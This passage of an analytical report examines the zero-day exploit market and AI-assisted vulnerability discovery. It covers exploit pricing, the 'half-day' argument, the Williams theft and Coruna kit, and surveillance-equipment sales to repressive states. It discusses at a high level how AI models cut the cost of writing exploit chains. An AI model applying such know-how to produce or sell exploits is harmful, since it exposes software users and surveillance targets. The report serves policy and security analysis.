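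A validated finding is still far from a working attack. In the $150 example, suppose it costs another $1,000 to work out whether each of the 100 flaws is exploitable, and that ten are. The total is $115,000, or $11,500 per exploitable flaw. The buyer of a chain also needs several compatible flaws, code that works on the target's particular device, and some confidence that nobody will notice the attack. In one Anthropic experiment, several hundred attempts at writing exploits cost about $4,000 and produced two crude ones. Both were for a test version of Firefox with security features removed, so the average of $2,000 isn't the cost of an exploit that works on an ordinary user's computer.

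An exploit's price can also differ from the cost of making it. An exclusive exploit chain can sell for many times its cost if the buyer has no other way into the target, while a vulnerability that was cheap to find may be worth nothing to an intelligence agency that already has several like it.

### The half-day argument

When AI systems are constantly searching a program for vulnerabilities, an exploit for it may be close to expiry before anyone sells it. Claudia d'Antoine of Margin Research, a small New York security firm, calls such an exploit a half-day in *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026). It is technically a zero-day, but a buyer should assume it will be short-lived.

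The argument rests partly on d'Antoine's claim that many of the best offensive researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they help train models on skills they once used separately. Popular software is the natural training target, and it is also what exploit customers most want to break into. Independent researchers then compete with systems that have learned from the best people in the trade and keep searching for vulnerabilities.

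A half-day also adds to the buyer's usual risks. The buyer or a rival may already own an identical exploit. The tool that found the flaw may belong to an outside company, so others may already know about the flaw. Some customers may refuse to pay much because they believe AI will soon make everything they need. Even so, d'Antoine thinks it would be foolish to treat half-days as worthless, and expects that supply could swing quickly between too much and too little.

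Several cases fit the argument. One version of XBOW's chain nearly failed because Google already knew about one of its flaws, and XBOW had to replace that part of the chain with a spare. Ellis describes a 2025 case in which Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers were apparently preparing to exploit. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Exploit Chrome V8 with High Success Rate* (2026) reports that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome versions. Google uses AI agents to draft fixes for Chrome, criticise them and write tests. Google's team of vulnerability researchers, Project Zero, moved to a 30-day disclosure deadline in November, according to the podcast Security Conversations.

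But an exploit keeps working until the target installs a patch, and finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) reports secondhand that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and that software makers had patched fewer than 1 percent. Ellis puts the median time from a publicly known attack to a patch at about 15 days, and says AI has barely shortened it. Half-days may therefore remain usable for a long time in software whose makers can't keep up, and for the shortest time in a browser like Chrome.

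Nobody has good lifespan figures for exploits found with AI. Ellis calls the RAND data, which end in 2016, the cleanest available but thinks they almost certainly overstate how long exploits last now. If d'Antoine is right, the first effects should appear in contracts. The $100,000 staged payment is worth about $98,500 to a seller when the monthly risk of patching is 2 percent, but only $86,000 when it is 20 percent, so sellers would have more reason to ask for full payment on delivery.

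### Whether the best chains keep their value

Ellis expects the market to split. At the bottom, the number of cheap flaws will overwhelm the less capable software makers. At the top, a few expert teams will sell exploit chains for the hardest targets, and the middle of the market will shrink. Pesoli and colleagues similarly predict that raw bug reports will lose value while production-grade chains remain a separate product. Both accounts depend on experts gaining more from AI than amateurs do. Ellis's example is a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which automated systems found 54 of 63 planted bugs and 18 real ones. Elite human teams had built all three winning systems.

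The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* takes the opposite view. It argues that researchers spend 80 percent of their time on work like solving huge jigsaw puzzles, and that everyone can now use AI models to do it. If so, much of the experts' advantage came from their patience with this work, and the models reduce the need for that patience.

Chrome has become the best test of these predictions, and the results count against predictions of scarcity. In early August the computer scientist David Brumley reported that leading models could exploit Chrome's JavaScript engine 73 percent of the time but never escaped the sandbox around it. That same week, XBOW's researchers and their AI agents completed a chain that escaped it. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* reports that Calif, another security firm, had already finished a five-flaw Chrome chain in June after about three months of part-time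 work with several AI tools, and collected $117,000 in rewards. Building a chain still takes skilled people, but it now takes far less of their time, which used to account for most of the cost.

The iPhone better supports the other side. In *iPhone* (2026), the firm Calif showed attacks on Signal and iMessage and promised to release everything in due course. The podcast Security Conversations describes Calif as refusing to sell a $50 million iPhone chain. That price is about seven times the most Crowdfense advertises for an iPhone chain, and there is no public sign that anyone offered it. However, Calif's Bruce Dang explained on the podcast in November, among other things, why iPhones are still hard to hack. Apple can also respond quickly, as iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* describes.

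Sellers still value single iPhone flaws. In July the Canadian firm Magnet Forensics, whose tools help police open phones, sued a former contractor and a competitor over one such flaw, according to Сизов (2026), in *Фірма, що займається хакерством iPhone, звинувачує колишнього працівника за крадіжку секретів*. Magnet said that publishing the flaw had alerted Apple and made the flaw less valuable to customers.

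Scarce chains are still exposed to the half-day problem, because a long chain has more parts that can be patched. If each of five parts has a 2 percent chance of being patched in a given month, the chain has a 9.6 percent chance of breaking that month. At 4 percent per part, the chance rises to 18.5 percent, and the chain's expected life falls from about ten months to five. A team that keeps spare parts, as XBOW did, can replace the ones that are patched. The need for repairs favours large, well-equipped sellers and makes maintenance a bigger share of what customers pay for.

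### Buyers who make their own

Governments and criminals can now make some of the exploits they used to buy. Google stopped a mass attack planned by criminals that relied on what it believes was the first zero-day exploit developed with AI, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. Some common types of exploit have also become much cheaper to make. The podcast Security Conversations puts the cost of making 948 exploits that take full control of Linux computers at $1.2 million with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, or about $1,270 each. On the same podcast, IBM researcher Valentina Palmiotti described an automated system that used older Claude models to produce Windows exploit chains from n-days for about $180 each.

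Some agencies cannot use the strongest tools. OpenAI restricts GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders. In OpenAI's own tests, the model completed 95 percent of advanced hacking requests, compared with 1.5 percent for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. An intelligence agency may also be reluctant to reveal its targets by searching their software on an American company's servers. Models with downloadable weights avoid both problems because an agency can run them on its own computers. The security company Forescout found that half of the models it tested could write working exploits unaided, including the downloadable Kimi K2.5. A year earlier, 93 percent had failed at exploit development.

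An agency that buys finished spyware because it has few engineers probably won't start making its own exploit chains soon. Agencies that already have skilled staff and buy exploits to save time are the most likely to cut back on purchases. These include some of the richest customers.

### Prices so far and the size of the market

No broker appears to have publicly blamed AI for a price cut or a closure. Zerodium closed in early 2025, before any of these results, and Crowdfense's top phone prices were the same in April 2026 as in 2024. Sellers were still advertising zero-days on criminal forums in October. Antipov reports that 27 percent of the offers were for exploits that turn limited access to a computer into fuller control, a type that AI now produces cheaply. However, price lists are slow to change, and private contracts may already be different.

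Rewards from software makers have changed more visibly. Pesoli and colleagues report that Google paid researchers more than $17 million in 2025, over 40 percent more than the year before, and has since adjusted its Android and Chrome rewards to favour the most useful reports. As easily produced reports multiply, higher rewards go to those with proof and a suggested fix.

AI's effect on total spending depends mostly on the most expensive exploit chains. The scenarios below split the central estimate of gray-market sales into ten expensive chains and 90 other exploits, with each group earning half the revenue. As before, they assume 1.5 buyers per exploit and an extra third for maintenance. The prices and quantities are illustrative.

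| Scenario | Top chains a year | Price of each | Other exploits a year | Price of each | Gray-market total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | $5 million | 90 | $556,000 | $200 million |
| Top chains become scarcer | 10 | $7.5 million | 270 | $56,000 | $180 million |
| Top chains also become cheaper to make | 10 | $2.5 million | 270 | $56,000 | $80 million |
| Buyers make half of these themselves | 5 | $2.5 million | 135 | $56,000 | $40 million |

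If the best chains become scarcer, the market shrinks only slightly, to $180 million, even though most exploits lose 90 percent of their price. Doubling the allowance for maintenance would raise that total to $225 million. The Chrome results make a fall in top prices more likely than a rise, at least for browsers, so $80 million to $200 million is a reasonable range for the next few years. The $40 million case is the hardest to rule out, because an agency that stopped buying exploits and rented computing power instead probably wouldn't announce it.

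## Tracing harm to the sale of exploits

A trade worth perhaps $200 million a year can do a lot of damage because a single exploit can be used to break into millions of phones. A government customer can use it against chosen targets, and a thief or reseller can pass it to users the original seller never dealt with. While the buyer keeps the flaw secret, everyone who runs the software remains exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

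Showing that an exploit did harm is usually easier than showing that its sale did. Many governments and criminals write their own exploits, and investigators can rarely tell from an infected phone whether the exploit was bought. Even if it was, the buyer might have found another way into the phone without buying it.

### Spyware and the people it targets

Spyware vendors use exploits to install their product on a phone without the owner's knowledge. Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware, used to rely mainly on one-time links in encrypted messaging apps and now increasingly uses malicious adverts, according to Decipher's *Google* (2026). Zero-click attacks need neither links nor adverts, and France's cybersecurity agency, CERT-FR (2025), notes that spyware installed this way usually doesn't stay on the phone permanently and leaves few traces.

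To trace harm to one of these sales, an investigator has to find the spyware, identify its maker, work out which government was operating it, and show what that government did with the information. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and Amnesty International do much of the forensic work. Court cases sometimes reveal information the companies would rather keep private. WhatsApp sued NSO over a 2019 attack on about 1,400 of its users, and an American judge found NSO liable in December 2024.

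Some victims are well documented. Investigators found Pegasus on the iPhones of almost two dozen staff at one Salvadoran news organisation, according to Security Boulevard's *Spyware Makers Topped Google’s List of Zero-Day Exploits for the First Time*. In March 2026 Italian prosecutors confirmed that a single spyware campaign had hit two immigration activists and a journalist in late 2024. A few days earlier, an Athens court had convicted three Intellexa executives and a businessman of offences including unlawfully accessing information systems.

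The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* reports that at least 80 countries have bought commercial spyware, and that 14 of the European Union's 27 members have bought it from NSO alone. A European Parliament committee concluded that the Greek government had facilitated the export of Predator spyware, which then reached the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia accused of war crimes. In December 2025, Google warned that Predator's users had targeted several hundred accounts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted* (2025).

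These cases are good evidence that governments used commercial spyware to invade people's privacy, which is a harm in itself, but weaker evidence that it led to arrests and killings. The Atlantic Council notes that states harassed and murdered their critics long before spyware existed, and finds little evidence that spyware causes them to do so. Spyware does make it easier to target people, especially people abroad. Police can arrest a journalist at home and take the phone, but they can't do that to an exile or a foreign president, so buying spyware probably makes the most difference when the target is out of the government's reach.

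The public record also leaves out most of the benefits. Few governments have tried to show what legitimate police work spyware has made possible, so the known cases are mostly abuses.

### Fifteen zero-days against twelve

Google's annual count covers more cases than individual investigations do. Charrier and colleagues recorded 90 zero-days in use in 2025, and Google could attribute 42 of them to a type of attacker, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. It firmly attributed 15 to spyware vendors and their customers and 12 to state espionage groups. Decipher gives the totals as 18 and 15, which evidently include the cases Google considers likely. Criminals account for the remaining nine of the 42. This was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to state espionage groups.

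The lead is small, and more than half of the zero-days have no known user. Spyware vendors' share of the total could be anywhere from 20 percent, if they used none of the 48 unattributed zero-days, to 73 percent, if they used all of them.

The attributed cases also aren't a random sample. State groups often attack firewalls and other equipment at the edge of a network, most of which can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders. Google thinks its figure of 14 zero-days in such devices is too low. Spyware on a phone is also hard to detect, but Citizen Lab and Amnesty look for it among journalists and activists, so it is much more likely to be found on their phones than on a drug dealer's.

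Spyware vendors are probably also easier to identify than espionage groups. A vendor sells one product to many customers, so analysts who have studied the product once can recognise it again. An espionage group that uses a zero-day in a single operation leaves them far less evidence.

The count also measures flaws rather than attacks. Google says researchers recovered more complete exploit chains in 2025 than in earlier years, and several chains contained three or more vulnerabilities. Fifteen zero-days could therefore be five chains of three, and the count doesn't show whether they were used against a handful of people or thousands.

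Earlier counts show that the share of zero-days linked to private companies depends heavily on the sample. In 2021 the Atlantic Council linked 14 of 72 attributed zero-days, or 19 percent, to private companies, according to The Record's *More Zero-Days Have Been Linked to Private Companies Than Any Nation State* (2021). The equivalent figure in Google's 2025 count is 36 percent. These figures don't establish steady growth, because Google attributed half of the zero-days its own researchers discovered in 2023 to spyware vendors.

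None of these counts separates exploits that a vendor bought from those it wrote itself. Firmly attributing an exploit to a spyware vendor therefore provides evidence about the spyware trade, but only indirect evidence about the trade in raw exploits.

### The Williams case

Theft and resale can leave a different kind of evidence, which is identical code used by unconnected groups. Attackers who find the same flaw independently will normally write different code to exploit it, so groups with identical code almost certainly got it from a common source, or one got it from the other. Finding out how the code travelled is harder, and the best-documented example is Peter Williams's theft from Trenchant.

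Williams, an Australian, had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before joining one of the firms that became Trenchant. In April 2022 he opened an email account under the name "John Taylor" and contacted Operation Zero. Over the next three years he sold it eight exploit components that Trenchant had built exclusively for the US government and its allies. He copied them from isolated company networks in Washington and Sydney onto a portable drive, then removed anything that pointed to him or his employer, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, by Kim Zetter.

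Operation Zero's contracts were much like Hacking Team's. The broker generally promised one payment after confirming that the code worked and further payments if it kept working. In one deal, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. In December 2023 he signed a $2 million contract for a single tool, a price that court papers describe as consistent with a reward the broker had advertised that September. That tool accounted for about half of the money his contracts promised, although the average he received per component was about $162,500.

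In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its software. That month Williams became general manager, and the company had him oversee the internal inquiry. The inquiry found that nobody had broken into the secure network, though a former employee had improperly used an isolated device. Trenchant later dismissed another employee, who denied stealing anything. In June 2025, while the FBI was investigating, Williams agreed to sell another component for $500,000. He confessed in August, when agents confronted him with the evidence.

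In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. He had admitted causing his employer a loss of $35 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. That figure appears to come from the estimate he gave the FBI of what two of the eight tools were worth. Prosecutors asked for the full $35 million in restitution. In May the court ordered him to pay $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, Zero Day reports. All of these amounts relate to the company's losses and don't measure harm to anyone whose phone or computer the tools broke into.

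The evidence of resale is fairly strong. The US Treasury says that Operation Zero sold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Trenchant had already confirmed that a foreign broker was selling a component of one of its products. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians. He then sold the Russians at least one more tool.

There is much less evidence about victims. Prosecutors said hackers had "likely used" the exploits against numerous people, according to The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools*, but their public statements don't identify any victims. The judge heard about the damage to Trenchant and American intelligence in a closed session. Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, that Operation Zero also had commercial customers, and that Williams had chosen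 the tools he thought least likely to do harm. That last claim deserves little weight, since Williams had no say over who used the tools.

Williams stole the tools, so Trenchant's sales to Western governments didn't directly supply them to Russian buyers. But the stolen components were worth little to him without a buyer, and Operation Zero was openly advertising to buy such tools.

### Coruna's successive owners

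In March 2026 Google and the phone security firm iVerify described Coruna, a kit containing 23 iPhone exploits in five complete chains. It could infect an iPhone running any iOS version released from September 2019 to December 2023 if the owner opened a web page. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced the kit through three groups of users in one year. Roshan and Stein later found it in a large criminal advertising operation (*MoldyRoost*, 2026).

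| When | Who used Coruna | Whom they attacked |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor | Selected targets |
| Summer 2025 | A suspected Russian espionage group | iPhone users visiting compromised Ukrainian websites |
| Late 2025 | Criminals operating from China | Visitors to fake finance websites, wherever they were |
| May to November 2026 | The MoldyRoost advertising operation | People who tapped its adverts, in more than 47 countries |

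In 2025 the three groups used the same framework, so independent discovery is very unlikely. Google Threat Intelligence Group says it is unclear how the kit spread, but sees signs of an active market in "second hand" exploits.

All of this was n-day use, at least on the phones Coruna could fully take over. Apple had fixed the browser flaw in the newest chain in January 2024, about 13 months before Google first saw the kit. Coruna's known victims were therefore people who hadn't updated their phones.

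Some of the exploits were once zero-days. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky noticed suspicious traffic from iPhones on its own office network and uncovered a spying campaign, which it named Operation Triangulation. Kaspersky's *Coruna* reports that one exploit in the kit is an updated version of one from that campaign. Kaspersky based this on similarities in the code itself, since the details of the flaws were public by then and others could have written new exploits for them. The kit's four other exploits for the same layer of the phone's defences share that code too. Kaspersky concludes that Coruna was designed as a whole rather than assembled from different sources.

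Several pieces of evidence suggest the kit is American. Its developers wrote detailed comments in native English, and iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole says it resembles other tools that researchers have publicly linked to the US government. iVerify's *Coruna Exploit* (2026) states that the United States built it and that someone later leaked or stole it. According to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools told TechCrunch anonymously that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit.

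Coruna is likely American in origin and Trenchant's involvement is plausible, but the claim that Williams sold it to Operation Zero is a guess. The dates are consistent with it, because he was selling tools from 2022 to 2025 and Coruna's code checks for an iPhone version that Apple released in December 2023. But he admitted to stealing eight components, and Coruna contains 23 exploits. One component might have contained several exploits, or the kit might have leaked by another route. The public court records don't include the names of the products he sold, and nobody has shown publicly how a surveillance vendor's customer got the kit.

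The harm done by Coruna's later users is easier to establish. The Chinese criminals replaced the usual spying software with a program that searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. A second kit, DarkSword, spread in a similar way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups had been using it since November 2025. According to Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026), a version leaked onto the internet within a week of DarkSword being identified, and criminals began using it.

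iVerify found 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 scans by consumers using its free checks, reports Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*. About three-quarters of the firm's detections involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. If that proportion holds for consumers, the criminals had infected about eight phones in every 10,000 scans. It would be wrong to apply this rate to every iPhone in the world, because people who suspect a problem are more likely to run a check. iVerify also sells protection against such attacks. Still, the firm scanned hundreds of thousands of consumer devices, so the infections it found probably number in the hundreds at least.

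Other evidence suggests the campaign was large. Roshan and Stein linked more than 480 advertising domains to MoldyRoost. In a separate attack on 16 November 2026, criminals hijacked scripts on the websites of 178 organisations and used them to deliver the same two kits to iPhones. Two weeks later, WhatsApp said it would require users with vulnerable iPhone software to update, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026). Telegram had already warned of hacking "on a massive scale". Neither company named the kits, but The Hacker News considers them the likely cause.

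Coruna is the strongest case for blaming the exploit trade for harm to ordinary people, but the evidence does not show that a sale led to the harm. A government employee could have leaked the original, a customer could have resold it, or criminals could have copied it from an infected website. DarkSword's public leak shows that a buyer may need to pay very little for an exploit once other people have started using it.

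### EternalBlue, which the NSA made itself

Exploits can also leak from the agencies that make them. The NSA developed EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. The following month, North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, which locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to multinational companies and caused billions of dollars of damage.

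A ban on buying exploits wouldn't have prevented any of this. Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017, so these were n-day attacks, like Coruna's. EternalBlue was far more destructive because it let malware spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything, while Coruna infects only people who open a malicious web page.

Selling an exploit adds to the risk that it will leak, because each company that holds a copy employs people who could steal it, and each customer has computers that someone could break into. EternalBlue shows only that an exploit can leak without being sold.

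### Flaws that stay open

Keeping a flaw secret can harm people who never encounter the buyer or the exploit. To prove this harm, an investigator would need to show that a second attacker found and used the flaw while the buyer was keeping it secret, and that the researcher who sold it would have reported it to the software's maker if nobody had offered to buy it. Governments don't publish when they buy exploits, so this harm is almost impossible to demonstrate from public evidence.

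As a rough estimate, suppose researchers sell 100 exploits a year. In the RAND data, someone else found and publicly disclosed 21 percent of flaws within a year, and most of those finders were presumably reporting the flaws rather than using them in attacks. If one finder in ten were an attacker, a second party would be attacking people with about two of the 100 flaws. That is few compared with the 90 zero-days Google saw in use in 2025. But the one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the data leave out attackers who were never caught. AI has also made rediscovery more likely since the data ended in 2016.

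A researcher who can't sell an exploit to a government might report the flaw for a reward, sell it to criminals, or never look for it. The software becomes safer only if the flaw is reported and patched. Google's reward of $250,000 for XBOW's Chrome chain suggests that reporting can now compete with selling for some products, but reporting paid far less than brokers' advertised prices when most of the exploits in RAND's records were new.

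Governments also disclose some of the flaws they hold. The United States disclosed 39 zero-days in 2023, according to a headline in Zero Day. Attackers also sometimes expose an exploit by using it. Whoever ran Operation Triangulation attacked a security company, which reported the flaws to Apple, and Apple fixed them.

The broker Adriel Desautels argues that disclosure puts people at risk because criminals exploit a published flaw faster than most organisations install the patch. The 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange support his argument, since mass exploitation began a day after the patch was released. But a patch gives users a way to protect themselves, which they lack when only a buyer knows about the flaw. Desautels's argument is a better reason to install updates quickly than to leave flaws unfixed.

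### Most break-ins don't need a zero-day

Desautels makes a broader objection in Netragard's *Selling zero-day’s doesn’t increase your risk, here’s why*. He says the legitimate exploit market poses an immeasurably small risk, if any, and distracts people from the ways attackers usually get in. His main evidence is a 2011 Microsoft security report. By his account, publicly known flaws caused 99.88 percent of compromises and zero-days caused 0.12 percent. More than 90 percent of the known flaws had been public for over a year.

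Desautels also cites the report's finding that fewer than 6 percent of malware infections exploited a flaw. The two figures are consistent only if the 0.12 percent is a share of attacks that exploited flaws, not of all infections. Zero-days would then account for fewer than one malware infection in 13,000, which makes his argument stronger than he seems to realise.

Attackers exploit flaws more often now. Verizon's 2025 breach report found that attackers first got in through stolen credentials in 22 percent of breaches and through exploited vulnerabilities in 20 percent. The 20 percent includes n-days, so the zero-day share must be smaller. Desautels's point still holds for most organisations, which would gain more from installing updates and protecting passwords than from worrying about exploits the NSA has bought.

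The statistics are less useful for judging the exploit trade. In a breach report, a Coruna infection in 2026 would count as an attack through a known flaw, even though a well-funded developer had probably built the exploit for a government while the flaw was still secret. Some of the harm Desautels attributes to known flaws may therefore be a delayed effect of the trade he defends. The figures also leave out zero-day attacks that nobody detects.

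Measuring harm by the share of incidents also treats every incident as equally serious. At 0.12 percent, zero-days would account for 120 of every 100,000 compromises. If each of those did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary infection, zero-days would account for about 55 percent of the total harm. Nobody knows the right multiple. A multiple of 1,000 may be too low when comparing a dissident's phone in the hands of a secret police force with a computer that a criminal uses to send spam. It is far too high for a zero-day that gets an attacker into one unimportant computer.

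Criminal use of zero-days can also be serious. In August 2025, weeks before a patch existed, hackers began using a flaw in Oracle's business software to steal data from its customers. They later sent extortion emails to executives at numerous organisations, according to Charrier and colleagues, who don't say where the exploit came from. In July 2025, at least two Russian-linked groups used the same zero-day in WinRAR, a program for compressing files. They may have bought it from the same seller, or one group may have copied it from the other.

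Desautels had a financial interest in his conclusion, because Netragard was paying researchers at least $20,000 per exploit in 2011. He wrote that the firm would sell only to buyers in the United States, to keep exploits from accidentally reaching hostile parties. By 2014 one of its exploits had gone to Hacking Team, which sold to dozens of governments, and Netragard had no control over the final users.

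His best historical example is the Morris worm, which spread through several zero-days in 1988, long before there was much of an exploit market. It shows that attackers can get exploits without sellers, but not whether sellers give them more or better exploits than they would otherwise have.

### What would have happened without the sale

A government that can't buy an exploit may be able to make one. The NSA already wrote most of its own exploits, and AI is making it easier for others to do the same. An agency that can write its own exploits mainly saves time by buying one. That still matters if the agency needs to get into a phone this week, but it makes the seller less to blame for what the agency does over several years.

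The government could also use an n-day. Coruna shows how well this can work against people who don't update their phones, and a suspected Russian intelligence group used it against Ukrainians. The sale of a zero-day matters much more when the target has an up-to-date iPhone and is careful about links. Many journalists and dissidents with good security advice fit that description, so the exploit may make the most difference against the people whom spyware harms most.

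Finally, the government might buy from someone else. Suppose it uses a purchased exploit against 100 people, 60 of whom it could have reached with an n-day, a deceptive message or a seized phone, and 40 only with a zero-day. If the government had a 75 percent chance of finding another seller, the original sale is responsible for ten victims on average. But if every seller had refused and the government couldn't write its own exploit, all 40 would have escaped. An individual seller can therefore fairly argue that a rival would have made the sale, but this doesn't excuse the trade as a whole, because the argument depends on other sellers being willing to sell.

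How easily a buyer can switch sellers depends on the product. Agencies with few engineers can choose among many spyware vendors, and Intellexa has stayed in business despite sanctions and years of bad publicity. A reliable exploit chain for a new phone is much harder to replace, since perhaps a few hundred people can make its parts. The broker Operation Zero was in a worse position than most buyers, because Trenchant sold only to the United States and its allies and would not have sold it those tools. Williams therefore probably gave it something that no rival seller could have supplied soon.

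## Assessing sales of surveillance and filtering equipment

A government that controls its country's telephone companies can order them to install equipment that copies or blocks traffic, which lets it learn whom people call without breaking into their phones. Foreign firms make and sell this equipment. Investigators can often establish who sold it and what it can do, but linking it to a particular arrest is harder because police who read people's messages also get information from informers, seized phones and forced confessions.

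### Copying, sorting and blocking traffic

Almost everything a person sends over the internet passes through cables and switches that belong to a few companies, and an interception system copies the traffic there. On a fibre-optic cable, a tap diverts some of the light and lets the rest continue, so the sender notices nothing. On a telephone network, an officer enters a phone number and the system sends that customer's calls, texts and location to a monitoring centre.

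Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes a system of this kind that Pakistan's telecoms regulator requires operators to install. The German company Utimaco supplied the part that searches the operators' customer data, and the Emirati company Datafusion supplied the monitoring centre. The officer can see the pages a customer visits on unencrypted websites, but if a site uses encryption, the officer can see only which site it was.

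Deep packet inspection equipment then sorts the traffic by examining more of each packet than the address, which is all an ordinary router needs to send it on. Even encrypted connections reveal a good deal, including the size and timing of the packets. A browser usually sends the website's name unencrypted when it opens a connection, so the equipment can compare it with a list.

Based on the result, a filter can cut the connection, delay packets until a video becomes unwatchable, or send the browser a false address for the website so that the page never loads. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) observed false addresses being sent in China and connections being cut in Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria.

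Most of these functions have ordinary uses:

| Function | Ordinary use | Use by a repressive government |
|---|---|---|
| Copying traffic | Diagnosing faults, carrying out a court's wiretap order | Recording dissidents' messages |
| Sorting traffic | Managing congestion, detecting attacks | Finding people who use banned apps |
| Blocking or slowing traffic | Stopping malware and spam | Blocking news sites, slowing social media during protests |
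| Linking traffic to a customer | Billing | Listing everyone who visited a website |

An internet provider has much less need for a central system that links each website visit to an identity record and reports the results to the state. According to Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), Pakistan's current filter can use the national identity database to show which phone and SIM card were used to visit a site.

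None of this requires a zero-day, because the equipment works on traffic the network already carries. The state generally needs spyware on the sender's or recipient's device to read a properly encrypted message. Network equipment can help deliver that spyware. Pakistan's filter, for example, can insert it into unencrypted web traffic, though the spyware still needs a way into the device.

### Eagle in Libya

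In 2007 the French company Amesys signed a contract to supply Muammar Gaddafi's government with an interception system called Eagle. According to *Predator Files*, an investigation by Philippin and Suc published by the French news site Mediapart, Amesys had begun developing Eagle in 2006 at Gaddafi's request, and it was the first system able to monitor the internet across a whole country.

According to FIDH's *L'affaire Amesys* (2016), Amesys dealt with Abdullah al-Senussi, the head of Libyan intelligence, whom a Paris court had already sentenced to life in prison for terrorism. FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, helped bring the criminal complaint against Amesys, so it is also a party to the case.

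Libya almost certainly installed Eagle. Two Wall Street Journal reporters visited one of the monitoring centres in August 2011 and found documents, though the servers were gone. Libyan security archives, which a French judge added to the case file in 2015, show officials tracking activists by their email addresses.

Six Libyans have told French judges that interrogators tortured them and questioned them about their electronic messages. A student in Tripoli said officers played back recordings of her Skype calls and showed her printouts of her private Facebook conversations. A civil servant from Misrata gave up his email passwords after three days of torture. He believed his interrogators already had everything the passwords protected.

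This is strong evidence that the Libyan state intercepted people's messages and tortured them, but weaker evidence that it used Eagle to intercept the messages. Much webmail and social media traffic was still unencrypted at the time, so a system on the network could have collected the emails and Facebook conversations. But Skype encrypted its calls, so those recordings more likely came from an infected computer. Interrogators also questioned an artist from Misrata about recordings of his telephone calls. Amesys says its equipment couldn't monitor telephone lines, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys lawsuit re Libya*. If that is true, Libya must have had other interception equipment.

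FIDH thinks the sixth plaintiff's arrest in December 2009 suggests that the security services were using Eagle well before the 2011 uprising. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on his interrogators' knowledge of his emails, and they could have obtained the emails another way.

French prosecutors initially opposed the case, arguing in 2012 that selling equipment to a state couldn't in itself be part of a crime, but the courts let the investigation proceed. In 2021 investigating judges charged Amesys, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture. An appeal court upheld the charges against the company and the executives in November 2022, but dismissed those against the employees.

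The judges have since appointed a technical expert, but the case had not reached trial by April 2025, more than thirteen years after the original complaint, according to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*. The missing servers would have been the best evidence of whose messages Eagle collected, so their absence will make the expert's job harder.

After the scandal, Stéphane Salies, a senior Amesys executive, bought Eagle, renamed it Cerebro and placed it in a new company, Nexa. Egypt bought Cerebro for a reported €10 million in 2014, after Abdel Fattah al-Sisi's coup. French judges charged Nexa and four executives with complicity in torture in 2021, but an appeal court quashed the charges the following year. The court left the inquiry open, VOA reported.

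### Filters in Syria, Belarus and Egypt

Blue Coat, a California company, sold web filters to businesses and internet providers. In 2011 the activist group Telecomix published logs from Blue Coat filters running in Syria, where American sanctions prohibited such sales. Blue Coat then acknowledged that at least 13 of its devices were there. A distributor in Dubai had ordered about $1.4 million of equipment, telling Blue Coat that it was for customers in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2013 the distributor agreed to pay the US Commerce Department a penalty of $2.8 million, but Blue Coat faced no penalty.

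The Syrian logs are unusually direct evidence of censorship because they record individual requests that the filters blocked. They also include some information about who made the requests, so the security services could have used them to look for dissidents, though nobody has publicly traced an arrest to the logs.

During Belarus's disputed presidential election in August 2020, the authorities blocked large parts of the internet. Press reports said the blocking used equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company. The equipment had reached Belarus through a Russian contractor under a $2.5 million contract. Sandvine cancelled the deal that September, saying that someone had added custom code to its products to block information during the election. The police arrested thousands of protesters in the same weeks, but they took many straight off the streets, and those arrests did not require filtering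 equipment.

Sandvine disputed the evidence about Egypt. In 2018 Citizen Lab matched devices on Egyptian networks to Sandvine's PacketLogic product by how they altered traffic. It found the devices redirecting people to adverts, and similar devices blocking Human Rights Watch, Al Jazeera and the Egyptian news site Mada Masr. In 2023 it reported that a PacketLogic device had redirected Ahmed Eltantawy, an opposition politician who planned to run for president, to a site that would infect his phone with spyware. That attack used products from both trades, a filter to select the target and an exploit chain to infect his phone.

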